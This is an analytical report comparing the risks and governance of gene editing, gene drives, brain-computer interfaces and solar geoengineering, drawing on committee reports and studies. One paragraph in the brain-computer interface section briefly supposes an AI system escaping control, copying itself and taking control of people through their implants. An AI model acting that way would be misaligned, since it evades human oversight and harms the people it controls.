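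Ordinary medical review can handle all of this. Regulators know roughly what sickle cell disease does to people who go without the treatment, and they can pause a trial after one bad injury. They can also widen access gradually, as they did with Casgevy, which was at first only for patients aged 12 and over. In July 2026 the US regulator, the FDA (2026), approved it from the age of two. In October its British counterpart, the MHRA (2026), approved it from the age of five and promised to keep monitoring its safety.

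The evidence still has gaps. *Emerging Therapies for Sickle Cell Disease*, another review, points out that the trials excluded people with advanced organ damage. These patients may have the most to gain but may also be the least able to survive the chemotherapy.

### When embryo selection is enough

Somatic editing leaves eggs and sperm unchanged, so the growing number of treated patients can still pass their mutations to their children, as the July 2026 news feature *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out. Heritable editing could prevent that, but for most couples it is simpler to have a clinic create several embryos by IVF, test them and transfer one that won't have the disease.

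Sickle cell disease is recessive, so a child must inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent to have it. If both parents are healthy carriers, each passes on the faulty copy half the time:

½ × ½ = ¼ of embryos affected, and ¾ unaffected.

If a share u of embryos is unaffected on average, the chance that at least one of n embryos is unaffected is 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for five embryos and includes dominant diseases, in which one faulty copy of a gene is enough to cause the disease.

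| Parents | Unaffected embryos, on average | Chance of at least one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Both are carriers of a recessive disease | 75% | 99.9% |
| One has a recessive disease, the other is a carrier | 50% | 97% |
| Both have one copy of a dominant disease gene | 25% | 76% |
| Both have the same recessive disease | 0% | 0% |
| One has two copies of a dominant disease gene | 0% | 0% |

For two carriers, perfect editing would raise the average number of usable embryos from 3.75 to 5. That could help a couple who produce few embryos, but it's a small gain for a new and permanent risk. The last two rows show the only cases where editing offers something that selection can't.

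Such couples are very rare. Suppose a recessive disease affects 1 person in 3,000. If people paired at random, both partners would be carriers in about 1 couple in 780, but both would have the disease in only 1 couple in 9 million. The actual share of couples who both have the disease is higher, because people with the same disease often share ancestry or meet through clinics and patient groups, and because better treatment lets more of them live long enough to have children.

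These couples can also adopt or use donated eggs or sperm. The benefit of editing is therefore a healthy child who is genetically related to both parents. Many people want this badly enough to go through years of IVF, so an assessor shouldn't dismiss it, but it isn't the same as curing a patient who is already ill.

In 2025, Peter Visscher and colleagues argued in *Nature* that editing several genes at once might greatly reduce a person's risk of common conditions such as heart disease. Embryo selection can't match that, because it is limited to the gene combinations the parents happen to produce. But many of these genes have several functions, and nobody knows well enough what else the edits would change.

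### What panels have required for heritable editing

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published a report on human genome editing in 2017. The committee concluded that trials of heritable editing might one day be permissible, under strict oversight. Its main conditions were:

- no reasonable alternative;
- use only to prevent a serious disease;
- edits only to genes that researchers have convincingly linked to that disease;
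- replacement only with versions that are common in the population and associated with ordinary health;
- credible evidence on risks and benefits before any trial;
- follow-up over several generations that respects people's autonomy;
- continued public debate, and safeguards against other uses.

The follow-up condition may be the hardest to meet. Parents can enrol a child in a study, but the child can leave at 18, and nobody can commit future grandchildren to taking part. A regulator could therefore approve the procedure on the promise of evidence that is never collected.

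In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The experiment was easy to reject under the 2017 conditions. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent infection by washing the sperm, and the edits did not reproduce the natural gene variant that protects some people. A Chinese court later sent He to prison. Doctors have learned very little about safety from the experiment, because the authorities guaranteed the twins' anonymity and nobody has published their later health records.

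The US academies and Britain's Royal Society then convened an international commission, which reported in 2020. It said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes in human embryos without unwanted ones, which they could not yet do. It would limit the first uses to serious single-gene diseases and to couples who could expect none of their embryos, or at most 25%, to be unaffected. Couples who could expect some unaffected embryos would have to try embryo selection at least once first. Under these rules, two people with sickle cell disease might qualify, but two carriers would not.

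The commission also wanted to protect embryos that don't need editing. This is difficult because editing works best when the embryo is a single cell, but a clinic can't safely test an embryo until it has many more. Editing before testing exposes healthy embryos to risk for no benefit, while waiting for the test makes a mixture of edited and unedited cells likely. Couples whose embryos would all be affected don't face this problem, which is another reason to start with them, if anyone starts at all.

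In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and allied organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium. Many of their members develop somatic treatments and would suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public against the whole field, but that doesn't make their safety concerns wrong. A practical advantage of a fixed period over the commission's approach is that a company can't end it early by claiming that its method is now precise enough. The disadvantage is that the period isn't tied to evidence, so the technique might still be unsafe in 2035 or might have been ready in 2031.

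The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that researchers have used base editing on human embryos. Because base editing doesn't cut both strands of DNA, it should cause fewer large deletions and rearrangements. It can still change the wrong letter, and even with cleaner edits, researchers wouldn't know how a child would fare over a lifetime.

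Regulation has moved more slowly. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. In October 2026, a national dialogue discussed whether the country should ever allow the practice, and for what purposes, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). The same month, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) describes their proposal as a call for enforceable rules. Enforcement matters because a couple refused the procedure in one country can seek it in another.

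### How a gene drive spreads

An ordinary gene has a 50% chance of passing from a parent with one copy to each of its offspring. A gene drive can raise that to more than 90%, as GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) explains. The drive carries the instructions for Cas9 and its guide RNA. In a mosquito that inherits one copy, Cas9 cuts the matching place on the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across. Nearly all of the mosquito's eggs or sperm then carry the drive.

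Let q be the drive's share of all copies of the gene in the population, and d the share of offspring that inherit the drive from a parent with one copy. If the insects mate at random and the drive does them no harm, its share in the next generation is

q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q)d.

An ordinary gene has d = 0.5, which reduces the formula to q′ = q, so its frequency doesn't change. The result is very different for a drive with d = 0.95 that starts at a frequency of 1%.

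| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gene | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Gene drive | 1% | 3.6% | 12% | 37% | 80% | 99% |

Mosquitoes in a warm climate can pass through ten generations in about a year.

A smaller release only delays this. While the drive is rare, its share multiplies by about 1.9 each generation. Suppose ten mosquitoes, each with two copies, escape into a population of a million. If their descendants don't die out by chance, the drive will take about 11 generations to reach 1% and ten more to reach 99%. Releasing a thousandth as many insects therefore delays the spread by about a year.

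Natural selection may not stop it either. If the drive reduces its carriers' offspring by a share s, it still spreads from a low level as long as

2d(1 − s) > 1.

With d = 0.95, that holds for any s below about 47%. A drive can therefore spread even if it nearly halves its carriers' number of offspring, so researchers could use one to shrink a mosquito population.

Real mosquito populations are patchy, so a gene drive may stall where the insects are sparse. Cells also sometimes repair the cut made by Cas9 with a small error that stops Cas9 from cutting there again. If the drive harms the insects that carry it, those with the error will multiply. This could make a release fail, but it would be unwise to rely on that for safety. Mosquitoes also cross borders on the wind and in vehicles, so a drive released in one country's trial can spread to its neighbours.

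### Testing gene drives in stages

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms into the environment, but thought the potential benefits justified laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. It recommended moving from preparation to laboratory work, then to controlled field studies, staged releases and long-term monitoring, and deciding before each step whether to continue. It also asked for ecological risk assessment and for public involvement from an early stage.

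This advice is sensible, but it is hard to follow when a gene drive is first released outdoors. A drug company can give a new drug to 20 people and stop. Researchers can do the same with mosquitoes in cages, but the first outdoor release of a self-sustaining drive might already be the full release. Testing on a remote island would help, as would testing a version with its parts on separate chromosomes, which fades after some generations, but neither would reproduce all the conditions of a continent.

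No malaria project has yet released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild, but scientists in Tanzania have built one in the laboratory, as GeneBites describes. In allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026), Dickson Lwetoijera of the Transmission Zero project says the aim is to make mosquitoes that can't carry or transmit the parasite. Altering the mosquitoes should disturb the ecosystem less than removing them would, though the parasite might evolve resistance to the change.

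Political decisions can end a gene-editing project before biological problems do. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's government suspended Target Malaria, an international research project that had just released genetically modified mosquitoes there, though they didn't carry a gene drive. In November 2026 the news site SciDev.Net published *Malaria control*, an explainer on who controls the risks and rules of gene-drive research, which it described as nearing Africa.

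Waiting to release a gene drive also risks lives, since malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. If, for illustration, a drive had a 20% chance of halving that toll, each year of delay would mean 60,000 more deaths in expectation. An assessor has to weigh those deaths against the chance of ecological damage, for which there is no comparable figure. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. Cage studies and surveys of what eats mosquitoes can provide some of that evidence without a release into the wild.

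### The Forum's chapter on losing control of biotechnology

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) includes a chapter called "Losing control of biotech?". The report combines a September and October 2024 survey of more than 900 people with interviews and workshops involving 96 experts. Respondents ranked the risk from frontier technologies 33rd for severity over two years and 23rd over ten. Those ranks aren't specific to gene editing, so the chapter's arguments are more useful for weighing it.

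The Forum describes three groups of risk. The first is hostile use, since the knowledge and equipment needed to alter dangerous organisms are becoming easier to obtain. The Forum acknowledges that turning such work into a weapon takes considerable further expertise, but governments can't monitor laboratories as easily as they monitor nuclear materials. The second is harm to health, including off-target effects, rearranged DNA and long-term consequences that nobody can yet predict. The third is ethical, and includes the prospect of a rich minority buying genetic advantages for its children.

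The concern about inequality is well founded even for somatic editing. Casgevy's US list price was $2.2 million at launch, while most people with sickle cell disease live in sub-Saharan Africa.

The Forum is less convincing when it warns that a single nefarious use of human genome editing could lead to a "loss of control with cascading health impacts". Edits pass from parent to child by ordinary inheritance, so if each carrier has one edited copy and two children, an edited person will have, on average, one descendant per generation who carries the edit. A clandestine birth could be a disaster for the child and family, but the edit would not spread widely through the population. The warning fits a gene drive or an engineered pathogen much better, and the chapter mentions ecosystems only in passing.

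The Forum recommends intergovernmental agreements and a global ethical oversight body, but doubts that rival governments will agree on them soon. In the meantime, it suggests broad norms and points to a governance framework that a World Health Organization expert committee published in 2021.

### The 2020 bioengineering horizon scan

A horizon scan is a search for developments that deserve attention but that most people haven't noticed yet. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) recruited 38 participants from six continents, who listed 83 issues. Each participant privately scored every issue from 0 to 1,000 for its combined plausibility, novelty and impact, without repeating a score.

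Some people give high marks and others low ones, so the organisers converted each score x into

z = (x − m)/s,

where m is that participant's average score and s the standard deviation of their scores. An 800 from someone who averages 600 then counts the same as a 400 from someone who averages 200, if their scores are equally spread out. The 41 issues with the highest average z went to a workshop, where participants discussed each for about ten minutes and scored it again in secret. The top 20 made the final list.

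To build disagreement into the process, the organisers secretly asked two people to propose more speculative issues and another two to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. At least two "cynics" also researched each issue beforehand. Four of the devil's advocates' nine proposals reached the final list.

Discussion seems to have had a much larger effect here than in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eleven of the final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 in the first round. But only 25 of the 38 participants attended the workshop, so some of the change may have come from losing 13 voters. People also change their minds more easily about whether an issue belongs on a list than about the probability of extinction.

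Kemp and colleagues list agricultural gene drives among the issues likely to matter most in five to ten years, or 2025 to 2030. The drives could suppress pests and bring large economic benefits, but the researchers warn that one country or company might release a drive alone, without proper oversight or any way to recall it. They also raise a commercial concern that doesn't apply to malaria projects. A pesticide maker might prefer a drive that makes pests vulnerable to its chemicals again over one that makes them sterile, because farmers would have to keep buying the product.

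The 2020 list did not include editing human embryos. The previous scan, in 2017, had included human genome editing among the issues for the next five years, and He Jiankui announced the twins' birth the year after. The scan favored new issues, and by 2020 almost everyone in the field had heard of the twins, so the omission does not show that participants had stopped worrying about embryo editing.

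## Weighing brain-computer interfaces

Like a somatic gene edit, a brain implant puts one patient at risk at a time, and medical regulators can review both in much the same way. The larger fears about brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) concern what employers, companies and states might do if millions of people used them.

### From brain signals to words

When people try to speak, cells in the brain's motor cortex fire in patterns that correspond to movements of the mouth and throat. Paralysis can stop the muscles from responding while the cells keep firing. An implant records that activity, and software works out the intended words.

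*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people. In 2023 surgeons placed four small arrays, each with 64 electrodes, in the part of his brain that controls speech. The electrodes pick up voltage changes from nearby cells. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the latest pattern into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English and for silence. Language models then find the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. When he finishes a sentence, a synthetic copy of his old voice can read it aloud.

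The network has to learn each user's patterns, so the man began by trying to say sentences that appeared on a screen. The signals also drift from day to day, so a fixed decoder gradually becomes less accurate. Card and colleagues corrected for this by learning a small adjustment for each day and retraining the decoder in the background as he talked. He eventually needed no more than 20 practice sentences a day, and sometimes none.

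Other implants are less invasive but pick up less detail. Electrodes on the brain's surface let another person with ALS control a computer for three months without recalibration, according to the review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, but the system recognised only six spoken commands. The company Synchron threads its implant through a vein, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. This implant has 16 electrodes, according to the clinicians' review *Brain-computer interface*, while the speech implant has 256.

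A headband or cap needs no surgery, but the skull and other tissue weaken and blur the signal. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates questions for Congress, reviewed both kinds of device in *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) and reported that even the best worn devices can't measure brain signals very precisely. Some are still useful. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a headset that works with a robotic glove to help stroke survivors regain control of a hand. The evidence that consumer headbands improve concentration is much weaker, and some researchers attribute the effect to placebo.

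### What one man gained

Over nearly two years, the man with the speech implant used it at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He communicated 1.96 million words with it, at an average of 56 a minute. Without it, he could communicate 6.8 words a minute through an interpreter who had learned to understand him, or 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. The same words would have taken about 4,800 hours through the interpreter, compared with about 580 through the implant.

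Card and colleagues report word accuracy above 99%, but only for sentences they asked him to say. In his own conversations, the decoder got 53% of sentences completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if every word had an independent 99% chance of being right, the share of perfect sentences would be

0.99¹¹ ≈ 90%.

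The actual 53% suggests an accuracy nearer 94% per word. He judged "correct" strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake, but "mostly correct" could include a sentence as garbled as "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

A study with one participant can't show how often the implant would work for other people. The equipment also kept him at home, because wires ran through his skin to a cart of computers, and carers needed about 20 minutes each day to set it up. But he could barely communicate without help before he got the implant, so the lack of a control group hardly weakens the evidence that he benefited.

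### Injuries, failures and abandoned implants

The longest safety record comes from BrainGate, the research programme that the man with the speech implant later joined. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* covers 14 people who received implants between 2004 and 2021 and kept them for an average of 872 days. The devices caused 68 adverse events, most commonly irritated skin around the connector. Six were serious, or about one for every five and a half years of use. According to the review *Advancing stroke rehabilitation*, investigators linked no deaths, permanent disabilities or infections inside the skull to the device.

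The absence of such deaths among 14 people is encouraging, but with so few people, the true rate could still be as high as about 19%. Pooling results from other studies is difficult. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, points out that the groups are small and sometimes overlap, and that long-term monitoring is incomplete.

Infection is a particular danger where wires pass through the skin. *Neuromotor prosthetic to treat stroke-related paresis* describes a stroke patient who, despite regular cleaning and antibiotics, developed a scalp infection a week before surgeons were due to remove his implant. He had no fever or other symptoms, and staff found the infection only by looking closely. For electrodes under the membrane that covers the brain, *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* puts the risk of infection at 1–3% and of symptomatic bleeding at up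 to 4%. The side effects of wearable devices are mostly mild headaches and tiredness that pass with rest.

Implants can also stop working well. In 2024, some electrode threads in the first person to receive a Neuralink implant pulled back from his brain, and the company had to change its software to recover the lost performance. Scar tissue can weaken signals too, and GAO reports that nobody knows whether the scarring would prevent surgeons from replacing a worn-out device.

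Some trial participants have had working implants removed because nobody would pay for support after the trial, and others have kept devices they could no longer use outside a laboratory. An abandoned implant can still prevent the patient from having an MRI scan. The best-known example is from the neighbouring field of artificial retinas, where the manufacturer Second Sight nearly went bankrupt in 2020 and left more than 350 people with implants it no longer supported.

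GAO suggests putting money in escrow to support participants after a trial, and setting standards that would let one company service another's device. Escrow seems more dependable, because the money would still be there even if every rival had closed or lost interest.

### Trials in 2026

Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had more than 30 participants by late November 2026. The FDA had just allowed the company to start LINK, a pivotal trial of the kind companies use to support an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible, but Neuralink did not say how many people it would recruit or how long the trial would last. The company's implant is still experimental.

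Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active trials of device control and speech, and a planned trial for people with severe vision loss. BrainGate's second trial is also continuing. Neuralink's patients, BrainGate's first 14 participants, the man with the speech implant and the four people in Synchron's SWITCH study add up to about 50 people. The world total is higher because other companies have patients too. For example, Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that an implant from the German company Cortec let a stroke patient control a computer. Even the world total is far too small to reveal a rare complication.

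### What GAO, UNESCO and the Forum concluded

GAO spoke with 17 experts, including eight from technology companies, as well as people from patient groups and critics of the industry. It judged that the experts' affiliations were unlikely to bias its report. GAO set out eight policy options, from clearer user agreements to a common privacy framework for all BCIs, and explained the drawbacks of each. It didn't recommend one over another or estimate the probability of any harm.

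GAO's main concern about mental privacy is that US law protects the same data differently depending on who holds them. Medical privacy rules cover brain signals that a hospital collects, but may not cover those collected by a games company. Its experts also warned that user agreements can be unclear or predatory.

A less familiar concern is that a decoding error could be mistaken for consent to an operation or a contract. The speech implant's user did not rate about 8% of his 183,060 sentences (around 14,000) as mostly correct or better. He could see and correct mistakes on his screen, but a doctor or lawyer would be wise to confirm an important answer in another way.

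UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, took a broader approach. In November 2025, its member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology (UN News, 2025). *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (Feinholz, 2026) describes how 24 experts began drafting the text in 2024 and 160 experts from 80 countries discussed it in May 2025.

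The recommendation covers brain signals as well as eye movements, heart rate and other data from which software can infer a mental state. A guide by three national commissions for UNESCO summarises the main protections. Governments should not allow the technology to be used for social control or unlawful surveillance of people's mental states. Employers may use it only with workers who actively opt in and can later opt out.

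Manipulation becomes easier when a device both measures a reaction and responds to it. A game could detect when a player's attention is fading and offer a reward at that moment, thousands of times a day, until it had identified what kept the player spending. UNESCO asks governments to address such closed loops, as well as marketing to people while they sleep. GAO's assessment is less useful here because it left out devices that stimulate the brain.

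GAO describes ongoing military research on letting pilots control radar with brain signals while they fly the plane by hand, and on hands-free control of drones. It also cites a RAND report that found service members may be unlikely to volunteer without clear rules on their brain data. If too few volunteered, commanders might be tempted to make the devices compulsory. UNESCO's recommendation promotes peaceful use, but it can't force armies to comply.

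The World Economic Forum gave BCIs only a few paragraphs in the biotechnology chapter of its 2025 report. It wrote that their risks "appear distant" but that this could change over ten years, which fits the middling scores its respondents gave neurotechnologies in 2016. It also warned that a device might read its user's thoughts and give a company or state a form of control that the user could end only by having the implant removed. The speech implant decodes attempts to speak, which is far less than reading thoughts. Researchers have had some success decoding words that people only imagine saying, so the warning isn't fanciful, but decoding imagined words is still far from reading a person's private opinions.

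### Whether a BCI could cause a global catastrophe

A BCI could do harm on the scale people fear from AGI or solar geoengineering only if it reached a great many people and strongly affected each of them, and no current device does both.

| | Implants | Worn devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who has them | A small number of trial participants | Anyone who buys one |
| What they can detect | Attempted words and movements | Much coarser signals |
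| Worst likely physical injury | Bleeding or infection in the brain | Headache or skin irritation |
| How the user can stop | Switch it off, or have surgery to remove it | Take it off |

The strongest case for a sudden catastrophe is a security flaw that many implants share. Suppose 100 million people have implants that can stimulate the brain, and a fifth of those implants run the same software. An attacker uses a flaw in it to cause seizures, and 5% of the people affected die:

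100 million × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 million deaths.

For this to happen, huge numbers of healthy people would have to accept brain surgery, since too few patients have severe paralysis. The implants would have to stimulate the brain as well as record from it, and an attacker would have to reach them remotely. The manufacturer would also have to leave out a separate circuit that limits the current regardless of what the software does. Even if the number of people with implants doubled every year from 50, it would take about 21 years to reach 100 million. Smaller failures would probably appear in that time, and regulators could require fixes.

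Coercive monitoring could spread faster because it might need only headbands. A government could make them compulsory in schools and workplaces and punish people whose readings suggested disloyalty. If nobody could organise opposition without being caught, the regime might last for generations. This would be a catastrophe even if the devices themselves killed nobody. AGI raises a similar fear, that it could concentrate power permanently.

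Screening a population for disloyalty would require a cheap device that works on people who don't want to cooperate. Today's best decoders depend on cooperation, since the user trains them by trying to say known words. Even an accurate device would mostly flag innocent people if disloyalty were rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million are plotting against the government, and a headband correctly classifies 95% of plotters and 95% of everyone else. It would flag 950 plotters and almost 50,000 innocent people, so only about 2% of those flagged would be plotters.

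A ruthless government might not care if the headband was often wrong, because people who believed it worked could still be frightened into obedience, as with the lie detector. This makes the danger more plausible, since it doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. But it also makes the BCI less important, since phones, cameras and informers can create the same fear. The danger depends mostly on whether the state can force people to wear the device and punish them without a fair hearing.

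A BCI also differs from AGI and solar geoengineering in how its harm would spread. One state could alter the whole planet's climate, and an AI system that escaped control might copy itself. Each new BCI user has to be fitted with a device, so people would have more time to notice a problem and stop, provided they were still free to refuse. If a powerful AI took control of people through their implants, an assessor should count that under AI only, to avoid counting the same disaster twice.

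For now, most of the risk falls on individual patients, who can weigh it against a large benefit to themselves. A person who can no longer speak may reasonably accept a small risk of brain haemorrhage for the chance to talk to their family. Meaningful consent depends on accurate information, however. GAO's experts warned that companies could exaggerate the benefits to people with profound disabilities, and no surgeon can promise that the manufacturer will still exist in ten years. Consent would be weaker still for a lorry driver whose employer wanted to monitor fatigue with a headband, because the driver might lose the job by refusing, even though the physical risk would be trivial.

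## Weighing solar geoengineering

A country that opposed solar geoengineering couldn't opt out of its effects, whereas a patient can refuse a brain implant. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's 2016 survey rated geoengineering the least beneficial of 12 technologies. Scientific committees mostly agree that solar geoengineering would cool the planet, but they disagree about how far research should go, especially outdoors.

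### How the particles work and what they leave alone

In the most-studied method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up. Over roughly a month the gas turns into tiny sulphate particles, which scatter some sunlight back into space. Averaged over the globe, each square metre of the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps about 2.3 watts more, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025). To cancel that, the particles would have to reflect this share of the sunlight:

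2.3 / 240 ≈ 1%

Volcanoes provide the best real-world evidence. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo released 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The Royal Society estimates that the world cooled by about 0.3°C at the peak, while *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives a figure of up to 0.5°C. Models suggest that releasing a similar amount every year could cool the planet by up to 1°C, more than Pinatubo did, because the oceans would have longer to respond. This might cost tens of billions of dollars a year, which one rich country could pay alone. The aircraft needed don't exist yet and would take about ten years to develop.

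The particles don't stay up for long. If injections stopped, the share still in the stratosphere after t years would be about

e^(−t/τ),

where τ, the average lifetime, is one to two years. With a lifetime of one year, 37% would remain after a year and 5% after three. Carbon dioxide lasts far longer. About 20% of any amount released today will still be in the air in 1,000 years. Somebody would therefore have to keep replacing the particles until other measures had brought carbon dioxide down. Erbach puts that at around a century even with ambitious emissions cuts, if the aim is to hold warming at 1.5°C.

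Solar geoengineering wouldn't remove any carbon dioxide directly, so the oceans would keep absorbing it and becoming more acidic, which harms marine life. It also can't restore the old climate exactly, because greenhouse gases trap heat day and night, while particles have no sunlight to reflect at night or in the polar winter. Global rainfall would decrease more than if emissions cuts had produced the same cooling.

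The effect on each region would depend on where aircraft released the aerosols. Releasing them only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, could greatly disrupt tropical rainfall, whereas releasing them at about 30° north and south should cool the planet more evenly. But many climate models still misplace the Asian summer monsoon, on which billions of people depend, so nobody can predict with confidence which countries would lose rain.

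Carbon removal carries different risks from solar geoengineering. It reduces the cause of both warming and acidification. If a removal plant closes, the carbon it has stored stays in the ground, so warming would resume only as fast as new emissions caused it. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, calls carbon removal much safer. That is fair for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, but less so for fertilising the ocean.

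### What the committees concluded

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, compared both kinds of geoengineering in 2009. Its committee scored each method out of 5, with a higher score always better. Three of the methods show how much they varied:

| Method | Effectiveness | Affordability | Timeliness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric particles | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from air | 4 | About 2 | 2 | 5 |
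| Fertilising the ocean | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The scores were the committee's judgements rather than measurements, but keeping them separate was useful. A simple average would put stratospheric particles slightly ahead of air capture, at 3.5 against about 3.3, and would hide the particles' low score for safety.

In 2021 the US National Academies recommended spending $100 million to $200 million on research over five years, but warned against a programme designed to lead to deployment. They wanted the rules for research to develop alongside the research, with "exit ramps" for ending it if the risks looked unacceptable. They said researchers should release particles outdoors only in small amounts, and only to obtain data they couldn't get from models, laboratories or events such as volcanic eruptions.

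In December 2024, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers went further, according to Erbach, and recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using solar geoengineering. They also asked the EU to argue in global negotiations against its use. They still supported responsible research, with a review of the evidence every five to ten years.

The Royal Society returned to the subject in October 2025 and concluded that a globally coordinated programme could reduce many, but not all, of the harms of climate change, while a careless one could make some regions worse off. It would accept solar geoengineering only as a supplement to emissions cuts, if at all. It took no position on whether research should continue.

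For the 2025 assessment, the Royal Society also polled active researchers about ways of reflecting sunlight. The researchers rated stratospheric particles and two methods that use sea spray as clearly more promising than the rest. The poll covered effectiveness, technical barriers and scientific understanding, but not safety, which was the weak point in 2009.

The French Academy of Sciences, reporting in the same month with much the same science available, recommended a ban on deployment. It also opposed research aimed specifically at these methods, because such research might make the idea seem normal and discourage emissions cuts.

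No treaty has yet been written specifically for solar geoengineering. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to discourage geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, with an exception for small studies in controlled settings, and they reaffirmed this in 2024. In April 2026 the EU's member governments called for a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering. *Precaution means non-use* (2026), a legal study from the University of Amsterdam, concludes that international law weighs against using the technology. The principle of precaution can also support research, since a government that does none now may later have to decide whether to use the technology without knowing enough about it.

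### The dispute over outdoor experiments

None of these bodies recommends starting solar geoengineering now, and all put emissions cuts first. They differ on how much experimentation to allow. The US National Academies would allow small releases under strict conditions, while Germany's environment agency wants a legal ban on all field experiments. In Britain, the Natural Environment Research Council is spending £10.5 million on projects that use only computer models, according to UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £56.8 million programme that includes small outdoor experiments.

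A small test release is very unlikely to hurt anyone, because the quantities are too small to affect the climate. Researchers could use it to study how particles form, clump together and spread, which models represent poorly, but not to learn how the monsoon would respond to decades of injections.

Even after full deployment, it might take years to tell whether solar geoengineering was working. The Royal Society reproduces four simulations of the temperature in Beijing that have the same emissions and the same injections from 2035, and differ only in natural variability. In the ten years after injections begin, the city warms faster than before in one run, keeps warming in another, levels off in the third and cools in the fourth. A government could easily conclude that the programme had failed, or blame it for a drought that would have happened anyway.

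The dispute over small experiments is therefore mostly about politics, and both sides make plausible predictions. Opponents argue that each test builds equipment, careers and commercial interests that make the next step more likely. Supporters reply that a country suffering from extreme heat might start geoengineering anyway, and would do more damage if nobody had studied how to do it.

Local opposition has often stopped solar geoengineering experiments before they began, as when researchers cancelled those planned in Sweden and California. By May 2026, four US states had banned geoengineering experiments and 14 more were considering bans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* opposes such bans and argues that researchers should be free to reveal the technology's faults as well as its merits.

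A ban on public research might leave solar geoengineering to companies. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-US start-up that is developing its own particles and a system for releasing them, raised $60 million in October 2025, close to the budget of ARIA's whole programme. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) warns that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from geoengineering, and that governance is lagging.

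### Lives saved and lives lost

Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, were the first to compare quantitatively the deaths that solar geoengineering might prevent with those it might cause. They used a detailed climate model to simulate three worlds: one with the climate of the 1990s, one with twice as much carbon dioxide, and one with the extra carbon dioxide but 1.7% less sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the planet by 2.5°C, and reducing the sunlight offset 2.2°C of that warming.

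To convert temperatures into deaths, they used an earlier study of how death rates in 40 countries vary with temperature, age, income and local climate. They applied the results to 24,378 regions, with the population and incomes that one scenario projects for 2080. Each degree of cooling prevented about 4 deaths a year per 100,000 people. With 11.7 billion people, that comes to

11.7 billion × 4 / 100,000 ≈ 470,000 a year,

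which Harding and colleagues give as "over 400,000". For the harm, they took an existing estimate of deaths from air pollution and from skin cancer, which would increase if the particles thinned the ozone layer.

| Effect of 1°C of cooling | Central estimate, deaths a year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Heat and cold, 2080 | Over 400,000 fewer | From 2.7 million fewer to 1.2 million more |
| Air pollution and ultraviolet light, 2040 | 26,000 more | From 19,000 fewer to 73,000 more |

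Adjusted for population, the central estimate of the benefit is about 13 times that of the harm. Yet Harding and colleagues give only a 61% probability that the benefit is larger, because the ratio does not reflect the uncertainty in either estimate. Cooling prevents deaths from heat but causes deaths from cold, and the net effect is hard to estimate. Even without any pollution or ozone loss, the probability that cooling saves lives overall would be only 65%.

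The benefits would also be uneven. About 65% of people would live in places where the death rate fell, and 35% in places where it rose. For each degree of cooling, the central estimate is 4 fewer deaths per 100,000 people in Delhi and 14 more in Boston. Poor, hot regions would gain most, which favours the technology if the aim is to help those whom warming hurts most.

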